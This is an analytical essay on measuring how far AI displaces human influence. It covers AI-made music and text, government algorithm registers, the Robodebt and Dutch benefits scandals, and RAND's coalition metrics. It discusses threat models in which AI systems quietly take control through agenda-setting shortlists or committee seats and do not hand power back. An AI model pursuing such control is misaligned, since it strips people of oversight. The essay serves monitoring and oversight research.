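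The best figures for press releases and complaints are two years old. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI had written or heavily modified 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, up to 24% in corporate press releases and 14% in United Nations press releases. Growth had levelled off by 2024, either because most willing users had already adopted AI or because newer models were harder to detect. In biomedical abstracts, the estimated share more than doubled between 2024 and December 2025, which makes the first explanation less likely, at least for science.

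None of these studies covers television or online video, which take up far more of most people's day than press releases.

### Uploads and listening

Music has the best data on both what AI makes and what people choose, because the French streaming service Deezer runs its own AI detector on every new track. The figures below come from Simpson's *Daily deliveries keep increasing*, CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*.

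| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 18,000 | 18% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

These tracks account for only 1–3% of listening, according to Deezer's own announcement (Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by software that plays a track repeatedly to collect royalties. If both figures hold, human listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

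The gap between AI's share of uploads and its share of listening reflects more than listeners' taste. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so people rarely come across them by accident. The comparison also sets one day's uploads against listening to decades of recorded music, and most new human tracks probably get few plays too. A fairer measure would be AI's share of plays among tracks uploaded in the past year.

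AI music has nonetheless reached many people's libraries. Deezer found at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists of 57% of the 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026. In a survey that Ipsos ran for Deezer in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had no such tracks (Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*), though these were different people from the new Deezer users. One song among thousands is enough to count, so the 57% figure is consistent with AI music's low share of listening.

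Text seems to follow a similar pattern. Graphite found that most AI-written articles don't appear in Google results or ChatGPT's answers, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*.

### When people direct, edit or choose

AI rarely works alone in science, so its share of output is not a good measure of lost influence there. Li and colleagues' detector classed most of the passages it flagged as polished or paraphrased by AI, and fewer than 2% as written from scratch. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI helped with 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, compared with 37% elsewhere. A Korean biologist whose clumsy English used to put off reviewers probably gains influence over her field when AI edits her papers, even though the editing raises the AI share.

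The label "AI-generated" could cover both a newspaper whose editor commissions AI drafts and rejects half of them, and a news site where software picks subjects from search trends, writes the articles and publishes them unread. The editor who rejects half the drafts has more influence over the newspaper than one who prints human-written agency stories without reading them. To tell such cases apart, a monitor could take a sample of works and ask who chose the subject, who could have rejected the draft, and who decided which readers would see it.

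Listeners make a similar distinction. In the Ipsos survey, 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% objected to a full track made with little human involvement.

People keep less influence by choosing between AI drafts if the drafts are all alike. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports an experiment in which AI agents reviewed 60 ICLR papers, and their reviews had a narrower range of perspectives than human reviews. Three reviewers could each pick the best of five AI drafts and still send the same objections, so the submitting author would lose the benefit of three different opinions.

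### Does disempowerment begin with culture?

*Memetic Capture*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Sahoo, calls culture the entry point of disempowerment. It argues that people notice when they lose a job or when their votes stop mattering, but that culture shapes what they want in the first place. If AI slowly changed their values, they would experience it as a change of mind and have no reason to resist. Their politics would then shift, regulators would loosen the rules, and more AI would follow.

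In his account, AI takes over making cultural works, choosing which ones people see, and talking through people's beliefs with them. These conversations would matter most, because AI companions and chatbots could replace the friends and teachers who now shape people's values.

Sahoo proposes an index for each part. The index for making works is 1 minus AI's share of people's attention, averaged across types of culture with weights that citizens' assemblies would choose. Suppose a country gives music and web text equal weight, and AI works get 3% of listening and 12% of reading. The index is 1 − (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.12), or 92.5%. If statisticians instead used AI's share of new songs and articles, which is about half of each, the index would be about 50%. Sahoo is right to use attention, but the index counts each work as either human or AI, so it doesn't fit the case of the Korean biologist.

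His evidence is thin. He says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results and eroded trust within a decade, but he cites works from 2014, before most of that decade had passed. He describes his formal results as "not empirical claims", and one of them shows only that an AI product causes no cultural harm while regulators keep it off the market.

The argument is also hard to disprove, because Sahoo can say that capture hasn't happened yet if people object to AI culture, and that it has if they don't. Surveys so far show people objecting. Eighty percent of respondents wanted labels on AI music, and the share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%, while AI uploads rose sharply. People do struggle to hear the difference, since 97% failed Deezer's blind test in 2025, but AI music does not seem to have changed what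 they want.

Brazil fits the argument better. Brazilians are the most likely to think they have heard fully AI-generated music, and they are much keener on AI in music than other nationalities. But people who like AI music also seek it out, so the survey can't show whether hearing it or liking it came first.

An experiment could test whether exposure to AI music changes what listeners value. Deezer plans to let users hide all AI tracks from search results. It could turn the filter on for a random half of new users, then ask both groups a year later whether they care who made a song and whether they would support limits on AI music. If the unfiltered group cared less, exposure would be changing preferences as Sahoo predicts. Showing that disempowerment begins with such a change would also require evidence that it comes before changes in work and government. In the United States, young people's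 employment in AI-exposed jobs has already fallen behind, while attitudes to AI music have hardened. This is only weak evidence against Sahoo, because the cause of the employment gap is still in dispute.

### Who could keep count, and what labels would add

Most of the researchers who produce these figures have no duty to repeat their measurements. Visokay and colleagues' study came out of a summer institute for social scientists. Pew could rerun its analysis on each new edition of Common Crawl, but nobody can hold it accountable if it stops. Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, so it benefits if people see AI music as a big problem.

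National libraries would be well placed to count what AI makes, because many already receive a copy of everything published in their country. They also hold the older texts that researchers need to establish a baseline for human writing. Only the platforms have data on what people read, hear and watch, so a media regulator such as Ofcom would need the legal power to ask them for AI's share of listening and viewing time. Whoever ran the count would have to replace its AI detectors regularly. It could run the old and new detectors on the same sample for a year and publish both results, so that readers didn't mistake a change of method for a change in the amount of AI-made material.

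Watermarks and provenance labels would make AI content easier to count. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into its model's output, and a provenance label is a record, attached to a file, of how it was made. A watermark works like a marker word that people never use. If 70% of watermarks survive editing and 14% of texts carry one, the AI share is 14 ÷ 70, or 20%. This calculation doesn't require guessing how people would have written without ChatGPT, but it leaves out models that don't add watermarks, including freely available ones that users can modify.

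Two record-industry bodies, the RIAA and IFPI, want artists, labels and distributors to voluntarily mark tracks as "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", according to Music Business Worldwide. Uploaders who commit royalty fraud have a strong reason not to mark theirs, so Deezer will still need its detector. The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, an exemption that may cover much of the polishing that Li and colleagues found in scientific papers.

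## Can governments monitor how much they themselves hand over to AI?

Governments can find out how much of their own work AI does without detectors, because they buy the systems and employ the people who use them. Many already publish a register of automated decisions, which lists the algorithmic or AI systems that government bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first ones in September 2020, and by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI had counted 69 worldwide, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). Few governments make them compulsory. In an OECD survey cited in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026), 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three had a mandatory list of the uses.

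### What officials have to write down

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form that a public body fills in for each algorithmic tool. The short first part gives the tool's name, its purpose and a contact address in plain language. The longer second part covers the owner, the decision the tool feeds into, the data, the risks and the route for appeals. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), the standard applies to simple statistical models as well as AI if the tool significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly.

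Publishing records under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was voluntary at first, and fewer than ten tools had records in 2022. Ministers made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, through government policy rather than an Act of Parliament. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official who had to get departments to comply, explains in Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that teams that agree in a meeting don't always send in their records straight away. There were 59 records by May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). An August 2026 copy of Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

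The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets a body withhold information that could endanger health and safety, harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game the system. Ministers promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that they kept this promise. However, the promise didn't cover tools that departments had overlooked.

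The Dutch national register is larger, though voluntary. On 5 June 2026 it held 1,450 algorithm descriptions, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Each entry gives the algorithm's risk category, its status and any impact assessment, with free text on its purpose, legal basis and human intervention. Some of the 513 member organisations, such as the city of Maastricht, have published nothing, while Amsterdam has 69 entries.

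Some Dutch agencies know of far more algorithms than they have published. In a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the finance ministry reported that the tax authority had identified 84 algorithms with a significant effect on people and had published 35 entries so far. The national enterprise agency found 38 algorithms and published nine, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer.

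The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires US federal agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses, but only for five years, so the duty will lapse in early 2028 unless Congress renews it. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to state each use's stage of development, the problem it should solve, its outputs, the vendor, and whether it handles personal information. For deployed uses that an agency classes as high-impact, it must also report on testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes and appeals. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit an inventory. Other agencies may leave some uses out of the public version, though OMB tells them that avoiding embarrassment is not a valid reason.

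Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, counted 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. The growth rate for 2025 is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%, using an official 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. About half of the 3,611 entries were in pilots or in full use, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the data for Brookings, whether the growth came from new uses or better reporting, she said it was probably both, and also pointed to the large increase in NASA's list.

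Canada has a separate assessment and register. Since 2019, a federal directive has required departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. One question is whether the system will replace a decision that a person would otherwise make, which is closer to measuring delegation than anything in the other countries' forms. The register came out in November 2025 with 409 systems from 42 institutions. Officials compiled it from impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other existing documents, according to the Government of Canada's page for the dataset.

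Canada's register of government AI systems does not show how much the government hands over to AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) found that 86% of the systems served internal purposes and that the entries described the technology but rarely the judgement or training of the staff using it. The government plans a second version by the end of 2026, with information on accountability and quality checks, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026).

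The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but legislators have postponed the duty to register until December 2027. Companies that sell such systems will then have to register them, and public bodies will have to register their use of them. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section that the public can't see.

| Register | Entries | Legal force | Closest field to delegation |
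|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 136 (August 2026) | Government policy | How often staff use the tool and who reviews its output, in free text |
| Netherlands | 1,450 (June 2026) | Voluntary | Human intervention, in free text |
| US | 3,611 (2025) | Statute, until early 2028 | Staff training and appeals, for high-impact uses |
| Canada | 409 (November 2025) | Government policy | Whether the system replaces a human decision, in the assessment only |
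| EU | None until the duty applies | EU law, from December 2027 | The system's intended purpose |

### One benefits system and fifty chatbots

Suppose a welfare ministry runs 51 AI systems. One decides a million benefit claims a year, and the other 50 are chatbots that tell callers about opening hours. The next year the ministry closes 30 of the chatbots and uses the claims system to decide another 500,000 claims for a different benefit. The ministry's register of AI systems shrinks from 51 entries to 21, while the number of claims decided by AI rises by half.

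Das and Guha, who compared 8,368 records from registers covering 72 countries, warn against treating them as a measure of how much AI governments use. The British form has a field for how often and how widely staff use a tool, but each body answers in its own words and units, so nobody can add up the answers. The American form has no such field. A monitor would need three more numbers for each system:

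- how many cases it handles in a year;
- the share of those cases that it decides without anyone reviewing them;
- the share of reviewed cases in which staff overrule it.

The override rate needs the most careful interpretation. Suppose that the benefits system decides 800,000 of its million claims alone, and that officials review the other 200,000 and overrule it in 2,000 of them, or 1%. That low rate could mean that the system is usually right or that officials review its decisions carelessly. To help tell which, an auditor could take 1,000 of the reviewed cases at random and have other officials decide them without seeing the system's answer.

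If those officials disagree with the system in 80 cases, or 8%, then independent reviewers would have overruled it about 16,000 times a year. So officials may have deferred to the system in up to 14,000 of those cases. The true figure would be lower, since two officials who read the same file sometimes disagree with each other.

Without such a check, a department can describe almost any system as merely advisory. Brookings matched entries across two years of the American inventory and found that agencies had removed the high-impact label from 32 uses, nine of them law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of these, agencies said the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. That may be true, but an agency whose staff accept 99% of the output could give the same reason.

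### Laws, briefings and soldiers

Governments do more than make decisions about individual people. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how complex legislation is, what role AI plays in policymaking and the security services, and whether elections and other democratic mechanisms still change outcomes.

Complexity is a stand-in for whether citizens can understand the law. A statistician can count the words, cross-references and nested exceptions in each year's laws, but legislation was growing longer well before AI. AI might also draft a longer law that is easier to follow because it spells out every situation. Testing readers would be a better measure. A monitor could give the same 1,000 adults benefit rules from 2026 and 2036, and ask them to work out, without AI, whether a described claimant qualifies under each. If 60% got it right for the 2026 rules and only 40% for the 2036 rules,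 the law would have become harder to understand. Testing the same adults on both would keep a decline in reading skills from looking like a change in the law.

AI's role in drafting laws is easy to hide. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up an office to write and revise laws with AI, which it expects to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. Drafting offices usually keep successive versions of a bill, so they could record which clauses began as AI text and how much a person changed them. But who chose the policy matters more, because a minister who decided everything before the AI began drafting has lost no influence.

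Ministers also take advice from AI. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he regularly consulted ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained the technology secretary's ChatGPT records through a freedom-of-information request.

Government AI registers do not show how much officials rely on AI for everyday work such as drafting and summarizing. The US Office of Management and Budget lets an agency report each of 20 common uses, including first drafts of briefings and summaries of long reports, once for all its offices. The Canadian register excludes AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as virtual assistants, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Registering every use of a word processor's AI features would be impractical,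 but a cabinet office could count the papers in which AI wrote the recommendation to ministers, without publishing the advice.

Public monitoring is weakest in the security services, where people's ability to refuse orders still matters. Brookings cites *Wall Street Journal* reports that the US Defense Department used Claude to help with the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The public inventory of government AI uses does not list this use because the department is exempt.

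Researchers can measure whether voters still influence policy, but it is difficult. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with public opinion surveys. After they controlled for the preferences of the rich and of organised interest groups, average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics objected that average and rich Americans agree on most issues, which makes their influence hard to separate. The data predate modern AI, so a similar finding in 2036 wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

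### The same office promotes AI and counts it

The offices that run most of these registers also promote AI use. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* directs agencies both to update their inventories and to adopt AI faster. Britain's Government Digital Service, which builds AI tools for civil servants, also implements the recording standard, as a minister confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat promotes its register partly as a way for departments to work more efficiently.

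Governments have strong reasons to adopt AI. The British government estimated in January 2025 that digitising public services could save up to £45 billion a year, and Abu Dhabi aims to automate all its government processes by 2027. Three successive American administrations have made adoption a priority, according to Brookings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that the number of generative AI uses at 11 agencies it examined rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Kulveit and colleagues also expect rivalry between states to push each of them towards more automation.

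This conflict of interest can distort the figures in either direction. A department that wants to look modern has reason to list every chatbot it owns, but less reason to draw attention to a system that refuses claims, especially if the high-impact label brings extra paperwork. American data fit this pattern but don't prove it. In the study by Das and colleagues, 44 of the 272 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety fell outside the high-impact category in 2025, which exempted them from the questions on impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. Most entries gave no reason or a template sentence, so an outsider can't tell whether agencies had flagged too many uses in 2024.

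Das and colleagues also compared agencies' answers to four questions that were required for the same uses in both 2024 and 2025. One agency gave 89% of the new answers in 2025, and another accounted for 84% of the answers that had gone missing since 2024. Whether the public learns more or less about a system therefore depends heavily on which agency runs it. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on risk.

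### Two scandals without modern AI

Two cases have already severely tested governments' ability to monitor themselves. The systems involved were crude, but thousands of people received official decisions that no one had properly checked.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the agency estimated this by dividing a person's annual income from tax records by 26. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. The calculation spread her A$13,000 across the year as A$500 a fortnight, so the agency demanded money back. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year themselves. Under Robodebt, the agency sent about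 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method needed a change in the law. Journalists and campaigners publicised false debts from the start of 2017. That April the national ombudsman criticised how the agency treated people but didn't settle whether the scheme was lawful, and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level and the agency didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed out of public view and the scheme continued. It ended in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

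For more than a decade, until 2019, the benefits division of the Dutch tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay years of childcare benefits, often over small paperwork mistakes. From 2013 a computer model scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored high.

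The Dutch ombudsman reported in 2017 on the unfair treatment of 232 families. The same year, a senior lawyer in the benefits division advised compensation, but her managers didn't act on her advice. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court supported the policy of reclaiming the whole benefit. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, two persistent members of parliament and the parents' lawyer made the affair public, and the government resigned in January 2021.

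The audit offices in Australia and the Netherlands were not the first to expose their countries' scandals. A court was decisive in Australia, but Dutch judges contributed to the problem. Ombudsmen in both countries investigated in 2017, but the schemes ran for two more years.

The additional fields would have helped more with Robodebt than in the Dutch case. A list restricted to AI would have omitted Robodebt, because its calculation, a division by 26, isn't AI, but the British definition would cover it. The record would then have shown a roughly fiftyfold increase in cases, with hardly any human review. In the Dutch case, a field on human involvement would have given false reassurance, because officials did check the flagged applications. Much of the harm came from people's own choices in writing, applying and judging the rules, which a monitor that looked only at delegation would have missed.

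Neither government has fully closed the gap since. In its letter, the Dutch finance ministry scheduled the benefits division's algorithms for registration in 2026, a year after the tax authority's. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that researchers found many of them hard to locate or uninformative.

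### Auditors and legal duties

Both agencies had warnings in their files years before the public did, so an outsider with the right to read those files could have made a difference. National audit offices usually have that right. They also report to parliament and have no AI adoption targets.

National audit offices have an encouraging record on AI. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office published a review of 23 civilian agencies' AI inventories and recommended that 15 of the agencies correct theirs. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in detail in 2022 and found that six fell short of basic requirements. In October 2024 it reported that central government bodies were using or testing 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the public register.

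The Dutch government chose a less independent check on the register as a whole. In a September 2025 letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the responsible minister at the Dutch Ministry of the Interior asked the government's central audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries. That service is part of the finance ministry, as is the tax authority.

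The same letter rejected, for the time being, a legal duty to register algorithms. Municipalities also have doubts. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* reports the objection that legislators should first make clear what the duty is for and whether municipalities could meet it. A threshold would answer much of this. If the duty applied only to systems that handle more than, say, 10,000 cases a year, a village would not have to register its parking algorithm.

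A statute alone does not seem to be enough, since American agencies leave required fields blank. France gives its agencies a stronger incentive to comply. Since July 2020, a fully automated administrative decision there has been void unless it states that an algorithm made it. People who lose a benefit therefore have a reason to check for the notice, and agencies have a reason to get it right. A government could extend this rule to registration, so that people could challenge any refusal by an unregistered system, though some correct refusals would then be overturned on a technicality.

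Cheaper changes would also help. Das and colleagues recommend that agencies explain each reclassification and that governments keep old versions of every entry and give each entry a permanent identification number. OMB tells agencies not to reuse these numbers but lets them delete the column of numbers from the inventories they publish. Das and colleagues had to match entries partly by comparing titles and descriptions.

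Auditors visit a subject once every few years, and agencies can ignore their recommendations. Most auditors are accountants and lawyers who would need technical help with the blind test of reviewed cases. An auditor with security clearance might be able to give a closed parliamentary committee only totals for military and intelligence systems.

Britain's National Audit Office is not allowed to question the merits of government policy, a limit that suits a monitor. It could report, for example, that software had refused 400,000 benefit claims in a year without anyone reading them, and Parliament would decide whether that was too many.

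## Can the separate measures be combined into one test of human influence?

A parliament might get such a count from its auditors, the labour share from its statisticians and AI's share of music listening from a media regulator. It would still have to judge whether people were losing influence overall. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has proposed a way to measure very different kinds of decision in the same terms. Its paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision.

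### Counting the groups that can decide

A decisive coalition is a group within a decision-making body whose agreement is enough to settle the outcome. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who or what belongs to them. They also identify three ways AI reduces human agency. Organisations can remove people from decision-making roles or give AI systems decision-making power, and AI systems can shape which options reach the people who decide. RAND calls these human disenfranchisement, AI enfranchisement and AI agenda control.

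The table applies the metrics to the committee of five, which always decides by majority.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All human | With one AI | With two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two people leave | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIs replace two of the people | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Two AIs join the five people | 35 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

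In the last row, two people can now win a vote if both AIs support them, even though minimal coalitions grow from three members to four. Someone monitoring only coalition size would mistake that growth for wider participation. When AIs replace two people, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same, but one person can now outvote the other two with the AIs' help. That change is visible only in the coalitions' composition.

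Counting each AI as a separate member can also mislead. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. If the same model fills two of the five seats, its two votes will probably match. The committee then has only four minimal coalitions: the three people together, or the model with any one of them. If the model filled three seats, it would decide every vote alone.

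That committee would have reached the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". The description needs to be read alongside the other metrics because it also fits cases that don't involve AI. A jury that must be unanimous has a single minimal coalition, made up of all twelve jurors, and an absolute monarch is a minimal coalition of one. A monitor would therefore have to report who belongs to the last coalition as well as how close a society is to having only one.

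### A shortlist that settles the vote

Suppose all five people keep their seats, but an AI system picks three of 100 options for the committee to vote on. A count of who votes still gives ten minimal coalitions, all of them human.

The system nevertheless has more power over the outcome than any member. Suppose the committee compares the three options in pairs and adopts the one that beats both others, every member has a definite preference between any two options, and the system can predict the votes. The system can then get an option adopted by listing it with two others that most members like less. It can do this for at least 97 of the 100 options, because at most three can fail to beat two others. Any four options make six pairs and so produce six wins, so at least one of the four beats two of the others.

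A system can also change the outcome without favouring any particular option. If it ranks options by cost, the committee may never see an expensive option that most members would have preferred. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people don't know about the options that AI has excluded.

Power over the agenda is older than AI. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) analyses a body whose members take turns proposing a policy. Each proposal goes to an immediate vote, and one that passes replaces whatever passed before. In some settings where politics is largely about who gets what, the last proposer is effectively a dictator, most notably when enough members can make proposals. A civil servant who draws up a committee's shortlist also has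 a great deal of power, but the members can ask her why she dropped an option and replace her if they dislike the answer. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* argues that people may not know why an AI system acted as it did, or even exactly what it did.

A monitor could make this power visible by counting whoever draws up the shortlist, here the AI, as a member. An option then needs a place on the list and three votes, so each of the ten minimal winning coalitions consists of the AI and three voters. The AI can therefore block any option, though it can't pass one alone.

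An auditor could also test how much the shortlist affects the committee's decisions. For 20 randomly chosen decisions, a team of staff would pick three options from the full hundred. The committee would vote on both lists together without knowing who chose which option. If in eight of the 20 cases it adopted an option the AI had left out, a different shortlist would have changed about 40% of the decisions. Two teams of staff would also produce different lists, so the auditor would have to compare them with each other before attributing the changes to the AI.

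### What RAND recommends

Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations:

- Researchers should develop agency evaluations, which would measure when AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes or shape the options people see.
- Policymakers should consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure.
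- Organisations and governments should track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time.
- Organisations should assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

RAND is already working on evaluations called "agency audits", which Boudreaux says governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Testing a model alone has limits, because one employer may use it to correct spelling and another to reject applicants. But such a test could reveal tendencies that matter wherever people use the model. For example, a tester could repeatedly give the model the same 100 options in different orders and see which kinds it never shortlists.

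Participation rules would be easier to enforce than most of the measures in earlier sections, since anyone can count the people on a committee. But employees who approve whatever the AI recommends would satisfy these rules, and if AIs had no vote, every minimal coalition could be human on paper. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told CBS News that companies should build in "strategic friction", fixed points at which people have to get involved. These points can become routine approvals that staff click through forty times an hour.

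Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI system has authority over. These measures are useful as long as no one is rewarded for the results. If a ministry had to show an override rate of at least 5%, its staff could overrule the AI on trivial points until they reached it. A monitor would do better to publish the rate without setting a target, alongside the results of a blind test of reviewed cases.

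Some AI members of a committee may increase human influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory to work out how groups of people could control AI, a purpose close to the opposite of RAND's. It models a deployed AI system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into one result, so that researchers can judge the system by the criteria they already use for voting rules. If an AI held a seat on a town's planning committee and voted as 10,000 residents had instructed, RAND's composition metric would count one fewer human member, although many more people would influence the result. The monitor would need to record whose instructions each AI follows and whether those people can change the instructions.

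### When could people no longer go back?

Boudreaux, writing for RAND, gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the loss. AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to use it. And removing AI from many different decision-making structures would be costly and complex.

The committee example shows why a warning about lost control could come too late. Suppose ordinary decisions still take three of five votes, but changing the rules, including who may hold a seat, takes four.

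| Seats held by AIs | All-human majorities | Can people win an ordinary vote alone? | Can people change the rules alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0 | No | No |

With two AIs on the committee, the three people can still win any ordinary vote if they agree, but they can no longer remove the AIs without an AI's support. A monitor that tracked only ordinary votes would not raise the alarm until a third AI joined, which is one seat too late. Human influence also declines unevenly, since replacing the first person with an AI removes six of the ten all-human majorities. Moon and Boudreaux want their metrics to detect this kind of sudden acceleration.

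A whole society has no fixed number of seats from which to calculate the human share. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control, neither of which, it notes, has an agreed single measure. The gap could widen while safeguards remained adequate, or stay the same when they were already too weak. A government that announced a precise point of no return would therefore be guessing.

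Testing whether people can take over is more practical. A bank could turn off its lending model for a week each year and record how many applications its staff processed and how many mistakes they made. If staff managed 80% of the normal workload in 2027 and 50% in 2030, the bank would know they were becoming less able to take over, even if nobody could say at what point they no longer could. The bank would have to run the test without warning, because managers could otherwise hire retired loan officers for the week. Customers would wait longer, but hospitals already accept similar disruption when they practise working without their computer systems.

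Some experimental evidence shows that people's unaided performance can suffer quickly after they use AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Participants given AI help did better while they had it, but when they lost access after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. The researchers suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. The trials don't show how long the effect lasts, or whether it would be as strong in a loan officer with 20 years' experience, so each organisation would need to test its own staff.

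### Measuring one person's power

RAND's metrics apply to groups. Adam Oberman, a researcher at McGill University, has proposed a measure for one person who takes advice from an AI system that can do nothing except talk. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't work out the route herself. He models how the share of her behaviour that follows the advice changes from one round to the next:

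next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here η is how strongly the assistant's messages encourage reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and she starts with no reliance, she follows the advice about 54% of the time after ten rounds. That share eventually levels off at two-thirds.

Oberman defines a user's power as the results she could guarantee whatever the assistant told her. He proves that relying more on the assistant can lower this guarantee but never raise it. The proof assumes that the assistant could recommend anything she might do anyway, and that when she ignores its advice, her choice doesn't depend on that advice.

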